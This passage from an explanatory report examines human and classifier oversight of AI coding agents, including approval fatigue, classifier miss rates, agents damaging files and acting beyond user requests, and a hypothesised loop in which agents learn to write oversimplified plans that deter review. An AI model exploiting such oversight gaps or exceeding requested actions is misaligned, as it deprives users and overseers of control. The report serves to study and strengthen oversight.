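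In *Productivity Is Not Enough* (2006), Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe compared people who brainstormed in groups with people who brainstormed alone. Those working alone produced more ideas between them, but the ideas they selected were no better. In both conditions, the selected ideas were about as good as the participants' average idea.

Working alone first can improve selection, however. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010), Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich compared teams that worked together throughout with teams whose members first worked alone. The teams that started alone produced more and better ideas and were better at recognising which ones were good. This is another reason for a person at a choice gate to think about the problem before reading the agents' suggestions, although the participants were judging their own ideas, not an AI system's.

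A long list of ideas can also be less varied than it looks. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, gave nine language models 100 open-ended prompts, including requests for metaphors, titles and advice. On 93 of the prompts, the models' lists overlapped more than chance would predict. The overlap was much smaller on broad questions than on narrow ones, and asking repeatedly brought out rarer ideas that individual models produced again and again. A developer who wants real alternatives could ask each model for several ranked answers, merge the duplicates, and keep some of the rarer ones in the list the person sees.

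### Do people choose the design in the middle?

Image generators often show several versions of a picture in a grid and let the user pick one. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested whether this layout draws people towards the most typical version. Despite the title, they made the posters for the study by hand, because they could not have controlled how much an image generator's designs varied.

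For each of eight themes, they arranged posters on a scale from −3 (very sparse) to +3 (very busy), with 0 in the middle. Three independent raters checked the order. The researchers then made two sets of eight posters per theme:

- The high-variance set covered the whole scale: −3, −2, −1, two different posters at 0, +1, +2 and +3.
- The low-variance set stayed near the middle, with two posters at −1, four at 0 and two at +1.

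Fifty people aged 18 to 35 saw all 16 sets, with the posters in random positions. They chose the poster they liked most in one part of the experiment and the one that best represented the style of the set in the other. Participants noticed the difference in variety, rating the high-variance sets 5.7 out of 7 for variety and the others 3.2.

| Question | Chose a central poster, high variance | Chose a central poster, low variance | Effect size (*d*) |
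|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you like most? | 56% | 34% | 0.50 |
| Which best represents the set? | 66% | 38% | 0.61 |

The effect size is the average difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants, calculated here from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect.

Chen and Jiao conclude that greater variety pushes people towards the centre, but their count of central posters makes this doubtful. They always counted two posters as central, although the low-variance sets had four at position 0. If participants had no preference among those four, the two they counted would have received only half of the central choices. The true share in the low-variance sets would then be about 68% instead of 34% for the first question and about 76% for the second, compared with 56% and 66% in the high-variance sets. The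 reported effect could therefore disappear or reverse. Counting the choices of all four posters would settle this.

The results from the high-variance sets do not have this problem. Two of the eight posters were central, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them 25% of the time. Instead, they chose one as their favourite 56% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may have formed an impression of the average poster and been drawn to it. They accept that people may also have avoided extremes or treated the middle as a safe compromise.

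The study did not measure the quality of the posters, so it does not show that the typical choice was a worse one. A moderately detailed poster may look better than one that is nearly empty or overcrowded. To find out, researchers could have other people rate each poster on its own, or measure how many people respond to it in a real campaign. If participants preferred central posters to better ones near the ends of the scale, the grid would be leading them to worse choices.

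The same question applies to plans on a scale. Suppose the shop's engineer can migrate tonight, on Sunday, next week or in five weeks. Sunday and next week may look reasonable partly because they fall between extremes, and a developer could change which options are in the middle by adding another early or late date. Before choosing, the engineer could list what the plan must achieve, such as a successful test restore and completion before support ends, and reject the dates that fail. Chen and Jiao suggest showing the options a few at a time, but they did not test whether that helps.

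### Testing some of the rejected options

A laboratory could measure its scientists' judgement by testing a few of the hypotheses they reject. Suppose it can test ten hypotheses a month. The scientists choose eight from the system's list, and a program draws two at random from the rest. After 20 months, the laboratory has results for 160 chosen hypotheses and 40 rejected ones. If 40% of the chosen hypotheses and 20% of the rejected ones succeeded, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. That would be reasonable evidence that the scientists choose better than chance.

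The laboratory could compare the scientists with the Elo ranking in the same way, by also testing the highest-rated hypotheses. If those succeeded as often as the scientists' choices, the hours of expert review would be hard to justify on accuracy alone. The scientists should choose before they see the ratings. Otherwise they may follow the ranking, and the two methods will look equally good.

These tests take places that the scientists would have given to hypotheses they believed in. In the example, if the scientists' extra choices would also have succeeded 40% of the time, replacing two of them each month with random ones would mean about eight fewer successes over the 20 months. A laboratory that makes only a few choices a year would give up successes without collecting enough results to learn much, so several laboratories would need to pool their results.

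## Coding agents that ask for permission many times a day

A laboratory that tests ten hypotheses a month can spend hours on each choice. A programmer working with a coding agent, which writes code, runs commands and changes files, may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day. Each request is a yes-or-no gate, so the programmer has no minority position to choose. But choosing among competing positions many times a day would draw on the same limited attention, and coding agents have produced a lot of data about how people use that attention.

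### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a figure of 93% and warns of approval fatigue.

A high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. The three invented reviewers below each handle 1,000 requests and approve 97% of them.

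| Reviewer | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Catches half | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 10 | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average |

To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not accept everything it proposes. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and some may reject a plan just to change a detail. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, which is better evidence that people find the prompts a burden.

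The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

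### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

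Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with people watching the work and intervening when necessary instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. Only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can also come after a harmful command has run.

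Claude already often asks users of this product to choose between approaches. When it stopped on its own, it did so 35% of the time to offer such a choice and 11% of the time to ask for approval or confirmation. Claude writes all the options itself, so no independent advocate argues for any of them. Anthropic does not report how well people choose.

Code review is a slower gate, where a person decides whether to accept a proposed change, called a pull request, into a project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months,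 so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would still have inspected the code as closely as before. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that the agents had improved and the extra approvals were justified.

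### What replaced some of the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It handles actions in three ways:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, unless the permission is broad enough to let any code run.
- Edits inside the project folder go ahead because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
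- A classifier, itself a language model, checks everything else, including most commands and web requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive one could not lead the classifier to approve something dangerous. A choice gate carries that risk because it shows the person every agent's reasons.

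When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. Cursor, another coding tool with a similar system, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as having the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The online shop's migration is such a change, so its engineer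 would still have a decision to make.

### Do people catch fewer errors as requests accumulate?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

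| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The counts of 137 and 110 are calculated from the published totals. The testers rejected six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. A stronger test would place several dangerous commands at random points in each session.

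The 13.6% may also be too low for an engineer at work, because the testers were not using their own code and had nothing to lose, and the study comes from Anthropic, which sells auto mode. Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so readers cannot tell how well they distinguished harmless commands from harmful ones.

People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved every action. Others first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

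The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions that were blocked also fell, by 20.1 percentage points. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they then approved many of the actions they should have stopped. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

The published counts imply that people with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions and people who approved each action blocked about 60%, both far above 13.6%. The tasks and participants were different, Yan's sessions were short, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. People may search less carefully when bad requests are rare, as they usually are in real work.

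Mistakes are also easier to notice when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced defects that passed the available checks. The programmers often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, but readily spotted faulty work when a check failed. At the shop, an untested backup produces no error message until someone needs it.

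### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Asking for permission less often may not be enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the current design of agents weakens people's ability to supervise them. Agents produce plans, commands and results faster than people can review them, so people turn to shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. As agents do more of the work, people also get less practice and gradually become worse at recognising faults. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared to take over when it fails.

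The argument also includes a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to write confident, oversimplified plans that discourage close reading.

Mitchell and colleagues ran no new experiment. They support these claims with earlier research, but the feedback loop is a hypothesis. The evidence is strongest for the general problem that people accept wrong suggestions from automated systems and lose track of what the systems are doing. It includes research on coding agents, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lasting harm to supervisors' abilities is less direct. Some comes from personal accounts online, and one study measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, a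 very different task from approving commands.

Their proposals are separate from this evidence. One is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Another is to offer alternatives at important steps instead of one recommendation, which would make the gate a choice gate. They also propose regular breaks, rotation between tasks, and "canaries", which are known errors planted in a workflow to check whether the reviewer notices them.

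Of the proposals, the "reasoning probe" comes closest to asking reviewers to state their reasons. Before approving an important action, the reviewer answers a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" At the shop, an honest answer would be that the backup works, and giving that answer might prompt the engineer to check the backup. Mitchell and colleagues cite related research but did not test whether such questions help people catch agents' errors.

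At one minute per answer, the questions would add an hour and 40 minutes to a day with 100 requests, and people might start typing "looks fine" every time. The questions might also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

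A company could test whether asking for reasons helps people catch errors by planting errors and asking for reasons in only half of those cases. If asking for reasons raised the detection rate from 15% to 30%, about 120 planted errors in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Four hours of reading, or one

A choice gate takes longer per case than a permission prompt. Suppose the shop's agents handle 40 cases a day, and the engineer reads three positions for each, at two minutes per position:

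40 × 3 × 2 = 240 minutes, or four hours

If the agents disagree in ten of the cases and the gate sends only those to the engineer, the reading takes one hour:

10 × 3 × 2 = 60 minutes

Summaries could reduce this further, at the risk of leaving out the decisive reason.

In the earlier made-up example of 100 split cases, a careful person made 5.5 more correct decisions than the majority. At ten split cases a day, an hour of daily reading would produce about one extra correct decision every two days. That could be worth the time for database migrations but not for product descriptions.

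If only split cases go to the engineer, the engineer never sees errors on which all the agents agree. If the agents are right in 95% of the 30 unanimous cases, 1.5 wrong recommendations a day go through without review. Sending everything to the engineer might not solve this, since people in the University of Tokyo experiment often gave up correct answers when a unanimous panel opposed them. If the engineer noticed only 13.6% of these errors, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, three more hours of reading would catch about one error a week.

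Reviewing the extra cases could also leave less attention for the others. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for 25 requests and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only 64% of the actions. This result depends on an assumed pattern of fatigue, not on measurements of people.

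Disagreement is only one possible signal for choosing which cases people review, and a better signal saves work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At 40 cases a day, people would review about 16 cases with the first system and 12 with the second.

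### Checking some of the unanimous cases

The shop could have the engineer check three of the 30 unanimous cases each day, chosen at random. This would take 18 minutes if the engineer only read the positions. At an error rate of 5%, the sample would include a wrong recommendation about once every seven working days, so the check would mainly help estimate how often unanimous agents are wrong.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for how many checks this takes. Let *q* be the error rate below which the shop would accept skipping review. It then needs about 3/*q* checks in a row without an error, because if the true rate were *q*, a run that long would happen only about 5% of the time:

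(1 − *q*)^(3/*q*) ≈ *e*⁻³ ≈ 5%

To rule out an error rate above 1%, the shop needs 300 clean checks, which take 100 working days at three a day. The rule assumes that the engineer notices every error. If the engineer notices only half, 300 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 2%. At a detection rate of 13.6%, they rule out only rates above about 7%. A few thorough checks, such as restoring a backup, can therefore be more informative than many quick readings. The shop should also repeat the checks when it changes the models or starts using the agents for a new kind of task.

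### Sending cases by stakes and reversibility

Unanimous agents can still recommend something disastrous, so the gate also needs to consider what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the probability that the reviewer notices, *L* the loss this would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review, including delays and wrongly rejected recommendations. The review is worthwhile if:

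*pdL* > *c*

Suppose all the agents agree but have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the engineer would notice half of such errors. If a failed migration would cost $20,000, reviewing it is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $500. If a bad product description would cost $40, reviewing it is worth $1. A six-minute review costs $6 if the engineer's time costs $60 an hour, so the engineer should review the migration even though the agents agree, and skip reviewing the product description.

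Reversibility is easier to judge than the exact loss. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that used its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If an agent took 300 actions a day, a gate for irreversible actions would stop it two or three times a day at that rate. However, Claude made these classifications, and a command that looks harmless can start a harmful script. A reversible mistake can also be expensive if the shop is offline while someone undoes it.

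The shop could combine these rules. Suppose a mistake would be easy to undo in six of the ten split cases, so the workflow follows the majority in those. The engineer reviews the other four split cases, plus two unanimous cases with irreversible consequences and three cases chosen at random. At six minutes each, these nine cases take 54 minutes, slightly less than reading all ten split cases, and the engineer might also catch some unanimous errors. If a test restore succeeded, the shop could undo a failed migration, which would reduce the work further.

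### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirement: people must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse the system's outputs. They must also remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's recommendations.

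These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A database migration at an online shop would normally fall into neither category.

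Article 14 does not require a choice among competing outputs. A recruitment system could show one recommendation and comply, as long as the people overseeing it can understand and reject that recommendation. A gate that only let people choose among positions would not be enough, because all the positions could be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically meet such demands at every decision. A company could test this by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch late in a working day.
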